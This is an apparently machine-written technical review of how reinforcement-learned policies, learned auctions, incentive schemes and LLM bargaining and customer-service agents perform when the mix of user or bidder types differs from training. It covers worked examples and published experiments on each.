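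Even an explicit belief about the type may not be enough for adaptation if a trained network chooses the actions. In the example, the assistant never assigned the novice type a probability above 31% during training. A network that takes this probability as an input would not have been trained on a value of 90%, so it could respond poorly to one. A planner that calculates the return of each action from the belief avoids this problem if it has a good model of each type.

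The policy must also act well once it has recognized the type. In the simulated classroom, giving the tutor the state model from the right class did not fix a decision policy trained on the wrong one. An assistant that has almost never led a novice will probably lead badly, even if it identifies its partner as a novice with high confidence. Training on many mixtures, with the current proportions as an input, would expose the network both to novices and to the beliefs that arise when novices are common. The operator could then supply the estimated mixture after deployment without changing the network's weights.

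## Auctions, prices and contracts designed for an assumed population

Mechanism design is the choice of rules for self-interested people. The designer wants a good outcome, such as high revenue or getting scarce goods to the people who value them most, but only the participants know their own values. A mechanism uses their bids or choices to determine who gets what and who pays how much. If a seller asked buyers what a good was worth to them and charged that amount, every buyer would name a low figure. A second-price auction avoids this. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay, and bidding their true value is best whatever the others do.

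In a second-price auction, honest bidding is the best strategy whatever the mix of bidders. But to maximize revenue, the seller must also set a minimum price, and the best minimum depends on how bidders' values are distributed. For more complicated sales, researchers train neural networks on values sampled from an assumed mix of bidders.

### Prices offered to one person at a time

Brero, Eden and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning of Sequential Price Mechanisms*, trained policies that approach participants one at a time. In each round the policy picks someone it has not yet visited and posts a price for every remaining item, and that person takes whatever they like best at those prices. Nobody gets a second offer, so a participant gains nothing by refusing a good one. The policy receives a record of who took what and, in some versions, of the earlier prices. Its reward comes at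 the end and can be the total value of the allocation, the revenue, or the value received by the worst-off participant.

Their simplest example has one item and two people, each equally likely to value it at 1 or 3. To maximise total value, the policy offers the item to one person at a price of 2 and, if they refuse, gives it to the other for free. The item then goes to someone who values it at 3 if either person does, whatever the mixture of the two values, so the mismatch loss is zero.

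A seller who wants to maximize revenue needs to know the mixture. When half of the people value the item at 3, the best plan is to ask each of the two buyers in turn for 3, which earns 2.25 on average. If the share falls to 20%, this plan earns only 1.08, while asking the first buyer for 3 and the second for 1 would earn 1.4. The raw drop is 1.17 and the mismatch loss is 0.32.

A refusal can also be evidence about people who have not had an offer yet. Brero and colleagues proved that when people's values are independent, a policy that maximises revenue or total value needs only the list of remaining people and items as input. When values are correlated, it also needs the record of who took what, and it may be best to make an early offer to one person whose decision is informative about the others, then use that decision to choose the order of the remaining offers. In tests with 20 people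 and five identical items, policies given past prices and purchases substantially outperformed the best fixed prices.

The mix of types can also change through the correlation between people's values. Suppose each of two people values the item at 3 half of the time, and their values match in 90% of training episodes. If the first person refuses to pay 3, the second probably has a low value too, so the best plan is to ask for 3 and then 1, which earns 2. If their values later match only half of the time, this plan still earns 2, but asking for 3 twice would earn 2.25, so the raw drop is zero and the mismatch loss is 0.25. Tracking only the share of high values would miss this change, as in Ahuja's example of two matching attributes.

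In these experiments, the simulator drew values from a distribution the designers supplied, and the evaluations used new draws from the same distribution. The results therefore show how well a policy can learn for a known population, but not how it would perform with a different one. The reported curves average the best three of six training runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists reliance on accurate simulators among the method's main limits.

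### Auctions trained to be honest on average

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced RegretNet, which learns an auction from sampled values without reinforcement learning. All bidders submit their bids at once. One network turns the bids into each bidder's probability of getting each item, and another sets the payments, which never exceed the bidder's reported value for the expected allocation. Revenue is then a function of the networks' parameters, so training can follow its gradient directly instead of learning by trial and error.

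The harder part is to keep bidders honest. For a bidder i with value v_i, facing other bids v_{−i}, the gain from lying is

$$g_i(v)=\max_{v_i'}\,u_i\bigl(v_i;(v_i',v_{-i})\bigr)-u_i\bigl(v_i;(v_i,v_{-i})\bigr),$$

where u_i is the bidder's profit, v_i′ is the false bid, and the bids stand in the inner brackets. The literature calls this quantity "ex post regret", but it belongs to the bidder and has nothing to do with a policy's per-type regret. At each training step, an inner search looks for the most profitable lie, and a penalty pushes the average gain over the training distribution towards zero. Dütting and colleagues recovered essentially all the known optimal auctions for several items this way, and they trained auctions with up to five bidders and ten items. They also proved that a low average gain on the training sample carries over to fresh draws from the same distribution.

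The average gain from lying can rise when the distribution of buyers' values changes, even if the auction stays the same. Suppose an auction has a single buyer, who values the good at 1 or 2, and charges 1 if the buyer reports the low value and 1.5 if the buyer reports the high one. A buyer with the high value can save 0.5 by reporting the low one. If only 2% of training buyers have the high value, the average gain from lying is 0.01, but it rises in proportion to that share.

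| Share of high buyers | Average gain from lying | Revenue if everyone is honest | Revenue if high buyers lie | Revenue at the best posted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

When high buyers become 30 times as common, opportunities to lie increase by the same factor. A seller who assumed honest reports would expect revenue to rise to 1.30, more than any posted price could earn. If high buyers work out the rules and lie, the seller earns 1.00, less than a posted price of 2 would have earned.

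If the average gain from lying is exactly zero, no type that occurs in training benefits from it, and changing the mix of those types cannot alter that. A small positive average is a risk because it could mean a negligible gain for every type or a large gain for a rare one. A developer can distinguish these cases by recording the gain for each type.

A developer can also restrict the design to auctions that are strategyproof by construction, meaning that no type can gain by misreporting. Posted prices have this property, as do the sequential prices of Brero and colleagues. Dütting and colleagues describe networks whose structure guarantees it in some special cases, including sales to a single bidder. The restriction narrows the choice of mechanisms, as An and Du (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. A developer can instead train without the restriction and check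 the auction afterwards. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) adapts methods for verifying neural networks to this purpose, and a proven limit on every type's gain from misreporting holds under any mixture of those types. Some auctions trained without the restriction pass such checks. In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026), every reported RegretNet auction proved fully strategyproof, so such training does not always produce the weakness in the example.

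A bidder's gain from lying is hard to measure even before the mixture of types changes, because a weak search misses the best lies. You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, repeated the search with better starting points for auctions with three bidders and ten items. The average gain stayed at 0.0016 under RegretNet, but rose from 0.0016 to 0.0047 under ALGnet, a later design, and from 0.005 to 0.366 under RegretFormer. RegretFormer also had the highest reported revenue of the three, 6.18 against about 5.55, which You and colleagues attribute to the gains from lying that the weaker search missed. An experimenter who used a weak search on the training types and a strong one on new types would wrongly attribute gains that already existed to the change in mixture.

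### Bidders who know the mixture

In the two-type example, lying pays the same amount whatever the other buyers are like. In many auctions the best bid depends on the rivals' values, so bidders change their behaviour when they learn that the mixture has changed. A first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, is the standard case. Bidding the full value leaves no profit, so everyone bids less, and how much less depends on the competition they expect. *Time-Varyingness in Auction Breaks Revenue Equivalence* (2024) gives the formula for n bidders whose values are spread evenly upwards from a lowest value x: a bidder with value v bids

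$$b(v)=\frac{n-1}{n}(v-x)+x.$$

With two bidders and values between 0 and 1, each bids half their value, and the seller earns 1/3 on average.

Now suppose that high values become more common, so that the probability of a value below v falls from v to v², while the range of possible values stays the same. If bidders still bid half their value, the seller earns 0.40, as reweighting the old auction records would predict. But these bids are no longer an equilibrium, in which no bidder can gain by changing strategy alone. A bidder with a value of 0.6 can increase their expected profit by about 19% by raising their bid from 0.3 to 0.4. In the new equilibrium, both bidders bid two-thirds of their value, and the seller earns 0.53. A second-price auction also earns 0.53 in this population, and reweighting predicts this correctly because bidders still bid their true values when the mixture changes.

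When participants respond, a policy's return becomes

$$J(\pi,p)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,J(\pi,\theta;\sigma_p),$$

where σ_p is the set of strategies that participants use under mixture p. The mixture now appears twice, so linearity and the bounds that rest on it fail. The error can go either way. Here the seller earns more than the old records predict, while in the two-type example the seller earned less because buyers learned to lie.

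*On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance* (2023) makes the same distinction in general terms. Mechanisms in which honesty is a participant's best choice whatever the others report are strongly robust to errors in the assumed distribution. If honesty is best only on average over the others' types, a small change in the distribution can destroy that property. *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence* (2019) shows how to modify an auction of the second kind in advance so that bidders gain little by misreporting, with a limited loss of revenue, for all distributions close to the assumed one.

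Gatchel and Wellman (2026), in *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design*, studied games that share their players and strategies but differ in one setting. They point out that strategies close to equilibrium in one game may leave players with more to gain from deviating in another. In their simulated auction, five advertisers competed for four advertising slots, and the minimum bid varied. They trained one kind of neural network to predict payoffs averaged over all types, and another to predict an advertiser's payoff given its own type. They trained both on minimum bids of up to 8, then used them to find near-equilibria for minimum bids of up to 15 and checked the results by simulation.

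Within the range of minimum bids used in training, fewer than 2% of the proposed equilibria failed the check on average for either kind of network. Beyond that range, 44% failed when the network averaged over types and 2% failed when it used the advertiser's own type. This advantage appeared only when the training range was wide. When training covered minimum bids only up to 4 or 5, the two kinds of network predicted payoffs about equally well outside the range.

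The experiment changed a rule but not the mixture of advertisers, so it supports the point about mixtures only by analogy. The better network would not solve the reweighting problem by itself, because it separates payoffs by the advertiser's own type but still averages over the rivals' types, and those averages change with the mixture.

Participants can also influence what the seller learns. Counting fumbles revealed the share of novices because the fumbles were unintentional, but bidders may well bid low on purpose. An and Du describe earlier work on repeated auctions in which bidders exploited a seller who kept adjusting the rules in response to past bids, even though the bidders didn't know exactly how.

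### A robust contract against a tailored one

If a designer expects the assumed distribution to be wrong, a mechanism that guarantees a minimum revenue may be worth its cost. Bayrak and Bichler (2025) calculated this cost in *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection*. Their contract suits a firm that sells the right to open a franchise. The buyer predicts the profit and pays that amount as a deposit. The seller awards the franchise with a probability that rises with the prediction, later observes the true value at no cost, and refunds part of the deposit if the prediction was accurate. Under these terms, an honest prediction is the buyer's best choice whatever the true value. They found the contracts by linear programming, so the calculated cost contains no training error.

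They compared a contract tailored to values spread evenly between 0 and 1 with two robust contracts that assume only an average value of at least 0.5. The worst-case distribution for that average puts 75% of buyers at a value of 1/3 and 25% at a value of 1. The last column of the table is partly derived from their formulas and results:

| Contract | Average revenue, even spread | Average revenue, worst case |
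|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the even spread | 0.381 | about 0.314 |
| Robust, highest possible payments | 0.372 | 0.333 |
| Robust, payments on a straight line | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Posted price of 0.5, without inspection | 0.250 | 0.125 |

Bayrak and Bichler then moved the true distribution gradually from the even spread to the worst case, using 100 possible values. The robust contract with the highest payments overtook the tailored contract when the worst case had a weight of 0.324, and the straight-line contract did so at 0.716. The two distributions hardly overlap, so a weight of 0.324 means that nearly a third of buyers have changed type, which is a large error in the assumed mixture.

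The tailored contract and the better robust one earn similar revenue. The robust contract earns about 2% less if the assumption is right, and the tailored one earns about 6% less in the worst case. The posted price that is best for the even spread loses far more in the worst-case population, where it earns 0.125 and a price of 1/3 would earn 0.333.

The straight-line contract collects (8/9)v − 1/9 from a buyer with value v. Because this payment is linear in v, its average depends only on the average of v. The contract therefore earns exactly 1/3 under every distribution with an average value of 0.5, and its raw drop is zero for any reweighting that preserves that average. As part of the tradeoff for this guarantee, the contract pays buyers with values below 1/8.

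The worst case in this comparison is the distribution that most limits what any contract can guarantee, but the tailored contract may do even worse under another distribution with the same average. The results also cover only one buyer, and Bayrak and Bichler found that their approach does not extend easily to several buyers.

### Paying for honest labels

A designer who keeps collecting data can start with a large safety margin and reduce it as the estimate of the population improves. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to paying people to label images when nobody knows the right answer. A labeler's type is what they saw in the image. The system pays each labeler according to whether their report agrees with another labeler's, which makes honesty the best choice if the other labeler is honest and both are accurate enough.

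In their example, an image shows a cat or a tiger with equal probability, each agent who looks at it sees it correctly 90% of the time, and an agent needs a payment of 0.1 to make up for the effort of looking. Two honest agents then agree 82% of the time. The cheapest scheme pays each agent 5/32 for agreement and charges 5/32 for disagreement. The average payment is (0.82 − 0.18) × 5/32 = 0.1, which exactly covers the effort.

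If accuracy drops to 80%, honest agents agree only 68% of the time. The average payment falls to 0.056, so agents no longer gain by looking at the image, and the labels become worthless. Each agent still sees cats and tigers equally often. Only how often their observations match has changed, as with the two buyers whose values stopped matching.

A scheme that pays or deducts 1 keeps agents honest down to an accuracy of about 66%, but it costs 0.64 per label when accuracy is 90%. If the designer only needs honesty down to 80% accuracy, paying or deducting 0.28 is enough and lowers that cost to about 0.18.

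Han and colleagues proved a general version. If every incentive condition holds with a margin δ and no payment exceeds κ in either direction, agents stay honest as long as the probabilities they assign to the other agent's observation shift by at most δ/(2κ) in total variation distance. This follows from the same bound as for raw drops, because payments span a range of at most 2κ. For small shifts, the extra cost of protection grows roughly in proportion to the distance covered, but no margin can protect against every distribution.

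Their adaptive method, DRAM, first checks reports against true labels from an outside expert. It then estimates how agents' observations are related and sets a margin wide enough to cover the error in that estimate, repeating both steps in periods that double in length. With N agents and T tasks, the total paid above the cost of effort grows roughly as N√T, so the excess per task shrinks towards zero. Han and colleagues proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method that reliably keeps agents honest can do better in general.

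The researchers simulated three agents with accuracies of 68%, 70% and 72% over a million tasks. Honesty was the best strategy in all 1,000 runs, by at least 0.074 per task. But the simulated agents always reported honestly, and the researchers only calculated whether an agent would have done better by lying. The researchers also set the method's parameters from the true distribution, which a real designer would not know, and that distribution never changed.

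Han and colleagues argue that the margin also protects against fluctuations in accuracy. That protection weakens over time, because DRAM reduces the margin as its estimate improves. A drop in accuracy that would leave honest work profitable early on might make it unprofitable later. A designer who expects the population to change would have to keep the margin wider than the estimation error requires and pay for it on every task.

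### Direct tests with changed valuations

An and Du write that revenue and honesty can both degrade sharply when the population of bidders changes, and they list robustness to such changes as an open problem. There is little experimental evidence on this. At least two published experiments have changed the valuations facing a learned auction or pricing policy, but neither isolates how much performance a fixed policy loses when the same types appear in different proportions.

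*Auction learning as a two-player game* (2020), which introduced ALGnet, tested one bidder and two items. The highest possible value of each item rose steadily from 1 to 2, and the best attainable revenue doubled from 0.55 to 1.10. ALGnet kept training and adapted, while a RegretNet auction trained only on the original values did not. The support of the value distribution had changed, because RegretNet's training included no values above 1. Rising values can also hide the loss from a mismatch. If a single item's value is uniformly distributed from 0 and its maximum doubles from 1 to 2, a price of 0.5 earns 50% more revenue than before, but raising the price to 1 would earn 100% more.

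*Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing Via Actor-Critic Information-Directed Pricing* (2022) tests a change closer to reweighting. After 1,000 rounds, the distribution of average values across customer segments changed suddenly from one concentrated at low values to one with peaks at both ends, and its mean rose from 0.33 to 0.64. Both distributions cover the range from 0 to 1. Only the proposed method, ACIDP, found the new best price, while the others kept losing revenue at a steady rate. All the methods continued to learn after the change, so the result measures how quickly each one detected the new population. The customers also did not adjust their behaviour to the seller's learning, although bidders in a real market might.

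## Language-model agents facing new buyers and real users

A language-model agent bargains or helps users in ordinary sentences. Developers often train it on conversations with a second language model that plays the buyer or user. The second model gets private instructions, such as a budget, a goal or a lack of patience, which the agent can infer only from what that model writes. These instructions are the hidden types, so whoever writes them or sets how often each is drawn chooses the training mixture.

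Each training episode is a whole conversation, which a program or a judge scores at the end. In GRPO, a common method, the agent attempts the same task several times. Training then makes the wording of attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the wording of the rest less likely. The model playing the buyer or user usually stays fixed.

### One product, three buyers

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to sell one product while bargaining separately with three buyers. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any buyer, so it had to choose how to divide them among the buyers. In every market, one buyer had a budget of 40–55% of the list price, one had 65–80% and one had 100–115%. The simulator shuffled their order and made all three open with a bid of 25–30% of the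 list price, so the seller could not infer a buyer's budget from the first bid.

The score for a sale was the seller's profit divided by the profit at the list price, capped at 1. Failing to sell scored 0, and breaking a rule, for example by offering to sell below cost, scored −1. In one test, a stroller organiser had a list price of $34.99 and cost the seller $18.75. The trained seller asked for the full list price, and only the buyer with the largest budget, $38.37, raised its bid substantially, first to $18 and then to $32.50. The seller accepted and scored 0.85. Before training, the same model had sold the organiser for $19 without talking to the other two buyers, and scored 0.02.

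Liu and colleagues then tested the seller in a market that differed from the training market in several ways at once:

| | Training market | Changed market |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets, as a share of list price | One buyer each at 40–55%, 65–80% and 100–115% | Each drawn evenly from 40–115% |
| Buyers | 3 | 5 |
| Seller's messages | 7 | 9 |
| Opening bids | Fixed at 25–30% of list price | Chosen by the buyer |
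| Model playing the buyers | One version | Three versions |

These are the average scores over 256 episodes in each market:

| Seller | Training market | Changed market |
|---|---|---|
| Trained seller | 0.580 | 0.540 |
| GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort | 0.123 | 0.400 |
| Trained seller's starting model | −0.151 | 0.059 |

The trained seller's raw drop is 0.04, about the size of its standard error. But OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which wasn't trained for either market, gained 0.28, so it found the changed market much easier. One reason is that the buyer with the largest budget made the highest opening bid 64% of the time in the changed market, compared with 32% in the training market, where guessing would give 33%. If the best attainable score also rose, the trained seller's mismatch loss is larger than its raw drop. Training a second seller on the changed market would have given a lower bound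 on that loss, but nobody did this.

The trained seller closed 71% of episodes in the changed market, down from 83%, while several other models closed more than 90%. Liu and colleagues describe this as selectivity, because the seller kept a larger share of the possible profit when it did sell. A seller that still acted as if buyers came from the training population would produce the same pattern. In training, every market had a buyer who could pay the full list price. In the changed market, each of the five buyers has a 20% chance of being able to pay it, so about 33% of markets have no such buyer (0.8⁵). In those markets, a seller that keeps waiting for one can lose a sale at a lower but still profitable price. Separate deal rates for markets with and without such a buyer would show whether this happened.

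The share of deals that went to the buyer with the largest budget also fell, from 99.5% to 70.7%. Selling to a different buyer costs less in the changed market, where the two largest budgets differ by 12.5% of the list price on average, compared with 35% in training.

Even the change in budgets alone introduces new types rather than just reweighting the old ones, because about 40% of buyers in the changed market have budgets in the gaps between the three training ranges. A test that kept the three ranges but drew each buyer's range independently would still give each range a third of all buyers. But 30% of those markets would have no buyer from the top range, which never happened in training.

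The buyers' bargaining behavior also changed, even though all three versions of the buyer model came from the same training run. When free to choose an opening offer, the version used in the seller's training opened at 31% of the list price on average, and the other two opened at 35% and 37%. The earliest version closed deals about twice as often as the one used in the seller's training and left the seller a larger share of the profit. Including it may have offset some of the harm from the other changes.

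### Several products, six changed markets

*Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the task to three similar products and three buyers, each of whom could buy only one. Every buyer had a separate private value for each product, drawn uniformly between 40% and 115% of its list price. The score was the seller's total profit divided by the profit from selling everything at list price.

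The seller now has to match buyers to products. In a test with three video recorders, one buyer valued both of the expensive ones more than any other buyer did. The untrained model sold that buyer the cheaper of the two for $100 and then found nobody who could afford the other, so it scored 0.17. The trained seller sold the cheaper one to another buyer for $140 and the more expensive one to the first buyer for $240, and it scored 0.81.

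The researchers tested the trained seller in six changed markets. In every market, including the training one, its strongest rival was Kimi-K2.6, a much larger open model, with reasoning switched on:

| Market | Buyers, products, messages | Other changes | Trained seller | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 3, 3, 7 | None | 0.407 | 0.379 |
| Larger market | 5, 5, 12 | None | 0.444 | 0.322 |
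| Musical instruments | 5, 5, 12 | New product category with higher prices | 0.438 | 0.303 |
| More buyers | 5, 3, 12 | None | 0.559 | 0.443 |
| More products | 3, 5, 7 | None | 0.326 | 0.238 |
| Products vary in appeal | 5, 5, 12 | All values for a product multiplied by 0.5–2 | 0.452 | 0.317 |
| Buyers vary in generosity | 5, 5, 12 | All of a buyer's values multiplied by 0.5–2 | 0.449 | 0.349 |

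All six changed markets also used the three versions of the buyer model instead of one. In the first four, the distribution of buyers' values was the same as in training, so those results don't measure the effect of changing it. The scores mostly follow the size of the market. The seller did best with four messages per product and worst with 1.4. With five products and three buyers, at least two products must go unsold, which lowers the highest possible score. Liu and colleagues warn against comparing score levels between markets for this reason.

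The fairest way to test a change in values is to compare the larger market with the last two rows, which share its size, message limit, product categories and buyer models. The trained seller's score barely changed, from 0.444 to 0.452 and 0.449, but each score has a standard error of about 0.022, so the comparison could have missed a moderate loss. The multipliers also put about 38% of values outside the training range, mostly above it. The share of values at or above the list price rose from 20% to 42%, but the score ignores any payment above list price, and some products or buyers became hardly worth pursuing. The best attainable score may therefore have risen or fallen, so the size of the mismatch loss is unknown.

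The seller's lead over Kimi-K2.6 grew from 0.03 under training conditions to between 0.09 and 0.135 in the changed markets, which is good evidence that its skills carried over. But this lead doesn't measure how much the seller loses relative to one trained for the new market. If a seller trained for the larger market could earn 0.60 there, the tested seller would fall 0.16 short while still leading Kimi-K2.6 by 0.12. A lead can also shrink because the rival improves, which was the main reason the trained seller's lead over GPT-5.1 fell from 0.46 to 0.14 in the study with one product.

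A direct test of reweighting would keep the three buyers, three products, seven messages and original buyer model, but draw low values more often from the same 40–115% range. Every combination of values was possible in training, so only the proportions would change. Comparing the original seller with one trained on the new proportions would show how much performance the original loses.

### How training selects among behaviours

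Pretrained language models can already behave in many ways before reinforcement learning starts. A customer-service model sometimes acts on a request at once and sometimes asks a question first. One way to understand reinforcement learning is as a process that makes the behaviours with the best average scores more common. In a simple version, the probability w of behaviour k changes at each update according to

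$$w_k\;\propto\;w_k\,e^{\eta R_k},\qquad R_k=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,r_k(\theta),$$

where r_k(θ) is the behaviour's average score with users of type θ, p is the training mixture and η is the step size. The mixture matters because it determines each behaviour's average score. Suppose 95% of users in training give all the necessary details and 5% are terse and leave some out. The scores here are invented:

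| Behaviour | Detailed users | Terse users | Average with 5% terse | Average with 40% terse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.865 | 0.62 |
| Always asks first | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Asks only if details are missing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.895 | 0.86 |

During training, acting at once scores 0.065 higher than always asking. With η = 1, the odds of always asking relative to acting at once fall by a factor of about 665 over 100 updates. If the share of terse users then rises to 40%, a model that has stopped asking scores 0.62 instead of 0.80.

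Asking only when details are missing is the best behaviour under both mixtures, so training should eventually favour it. But its lead over acting at once is only 0.03, which is the 5% share of terse users times the 0.6 that asking gains with them. If this behaviour starts out a thousand times rarer than acting at once, it needs about 230 updates to become equally common. If only 0.5% of users are terse, it needs about 2,300. The number of updates needed is inversely proportional to the rare type's share, so a run of fixed length can end before the model has learned to serve rare users, and training cannot make a behaviour more common if the model never shows it.

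The order in which the one-product seller learned fits this picture. At the start, about a quarter of its episodes ended with a price below cost and a score of −1. This mistake almost vanished within 12 updates. By update 30, the seller was closing more deals, but at prices close to cost. It then learned to hold out for high prices and find the buyer with the largest budget, and the share of its deals made with that buyer rose from 56% to about 97%. Holding out was far more profitable than selling near cost, but the untrained model rarely did it, so it took longer to become common.

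Liu and colleagues did not vary the mixture of budgets or how often the starting model held out, so their experiment does not test the prediction about rare users. In the experiments with two hidden types, updates for the common type also directly weakened the response to the rare one, an effect the formula leaves out.

### Which simulated users make useful training partners

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) varied only the simulated users during training. They used GRPO to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant on conversations of up to five user messages. The hidden type was the user's goal, which the researchers extracted from real conversations. They gave the goal to the simulated user and the two models that judged the conversation, but not to the assistant.

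All four simulators started from the same model with 14 billion parameters. Three of them were ordinary chat models instructed to play a user: a plain version, one that began with a real user's first message, and one with randomly assigned personas, such as an impatient user. The researchers fine-tuned the fourth on what people had written in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with chatbots. They then compared the resulting assistants on 1,024 held-out conversations from the same collection, where each assistant wrote only the final reply:

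| Simulated users in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 61.5% |

The untrained assistant satisfied 51.1% of checklist items. Making the simulator's role-play more realistic helped, but fine-tuning the simulator on human messages helped more. The win rate rose from 68% to 75% when the fine-tuned simulator grew from 14 to 32 billion parameters, while larger role-playing models brought little or no gain. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over plain role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points of checklist items. There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where questions often have the same correct answer whoever asks them,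 so knowing the user matters less.

This benchmark may favour the fine-tuned simulator, because the simulator's training messages and the test conversations come from the same collection. As a separate check, 283 people talked with pairs of assistants and chose the one they preferred. The assistant trained with plain role-play won 51% of comparisons against the untrained one, which is no clear improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58% against the untrained assistant and 57% against the one trained with role-play. The gains were smaller than on the benchmark, but the ranking was the same.

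Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators not used in its training. Assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with the role-playing ones. Developers can run this test before paying for a human trial.

The experiment is strong evidence that the training population affects how well an assistant serves people, but it does not isolate the effect of the proportions of types. The fine-tuned simulator changes how common each kind of user is, and it also writes messages that a role-playing model may never produce. Training the same assistant with the same personas in several different proportions would separate the two effects.

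### Generating difficult customers

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes Persona Policies, a method that makes simulated users more varied without changing what they want. It adds instructions on tone, pace and how readily the user gives information. For example, a customer who wants to exchange shoes might write in fragments and withhold the order number until the agent asks for it.

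A program writes the personas, and a language model repeatedly edits the program's code to improve two scores. The first comes from a classifier that compares 19 features of the simulated user's messages with those of real users. The second measures how well a group of personas covers the range of real behaviour, which keeps the program from producing the same kind of customer every time. For customer service in retail and air travel, the researchers used 495 conversations with real people as the reference.

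To check the result, the researchers asked people to read retail conversations and judge whether the customer was human. Removing unreliable responses left 16 judges and 87 conversations. The judges labelled the customer human in 80.4% of cases with the generated personas, 80.0% with real people and 46.5% with the ordinary simulator. The personas can therefore pass for people individually, but a group of them may still contain too many impatient customers or too few confused ones. The coverage score doesn't rule this out, because it measures the distance from each real user to the nearest persona and from each persona to the nearest real user, which reveals little about how common each kind is.

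The researchers then trained two copies of a customer-service agent on equal amounts of data. One learned from conversations with the ordinary simulator, the other from a mixture of those and conversations with the new personas. Both were trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which the agent learns to imitate successful conversations, rather than reinforcement learning. Keeping only the successes can change the mix of customers in the training data. If easy and difficult customers are equally common but the agent succeeds with 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the difficult ones, difficult customers make up only a quarter of the successful examples.

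In the live trial, 36 people held 239 chats with the two agents across 30 tasks, without knowing which agent they had. The results favoured the agent trained with personas on most measures:

| | Ordinary simulator only | With personas |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Chats with unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Tool calls per chat | 7.93 | 4.98 |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

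The reported 23% gain in task success is relative, and the absolute gain is 6.9 percentage points. If the chats were split about equally between the agents, this difference has a standard error of roughly 6 points, even before accounting for each person having held several chats. An analysis comparing the agents within each task found that the persona-trained agent had about twice the odds of success, a larger effect than the raw percentages indicate. The direction of the result is encouraging, but the trial is too small to establish the size of the gain.

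### What trials with people can measure

A human trial can expose habits that an agent learned only because its simulated partners were unrealistic. The assistant trained with plain role-play earned higher scores from its training partner, and only the trial showed that people did not prefer it to the untrained version. Neither seller study included a human trial, and all the buyers in both were versions of one language model. A person might refuse to bargain with a seller who keeps repeating the list price.

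Trial participants are still a particular population, and a shop's customers could differ from them in wording, patience, goals and private facts. In the customer-service trial, the experimenters recruited people online, assigned them a problem and revealed its details bit by bit, with cards suggesting what to say next. The wording and patience were the participants' own, but the experimenters chose the goals and private facts.

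Each trial also compared agents within one group of people, so neither measured what happens when the proportions of types change. The agent with the better average could still serve a rare type worse than the other agent.

To find out, the experimenter would have to classify participants before their chats, perhaps with a questionnaire about how they usually deal with customer service, and then assign agents at random within each type. Measuring success for each type takes far more data than an overall comparison. An 80% chance, the usual standard, of detecting a rise in success from 30% to 40% for one type requires about 350 chats per agent with people of that type. If they make up 10% of participants, the experiment needs about 7,000 chats in all, compared with 239 in the customer-service trial. Recruiting the rare type specifically reduces the total to about 700.
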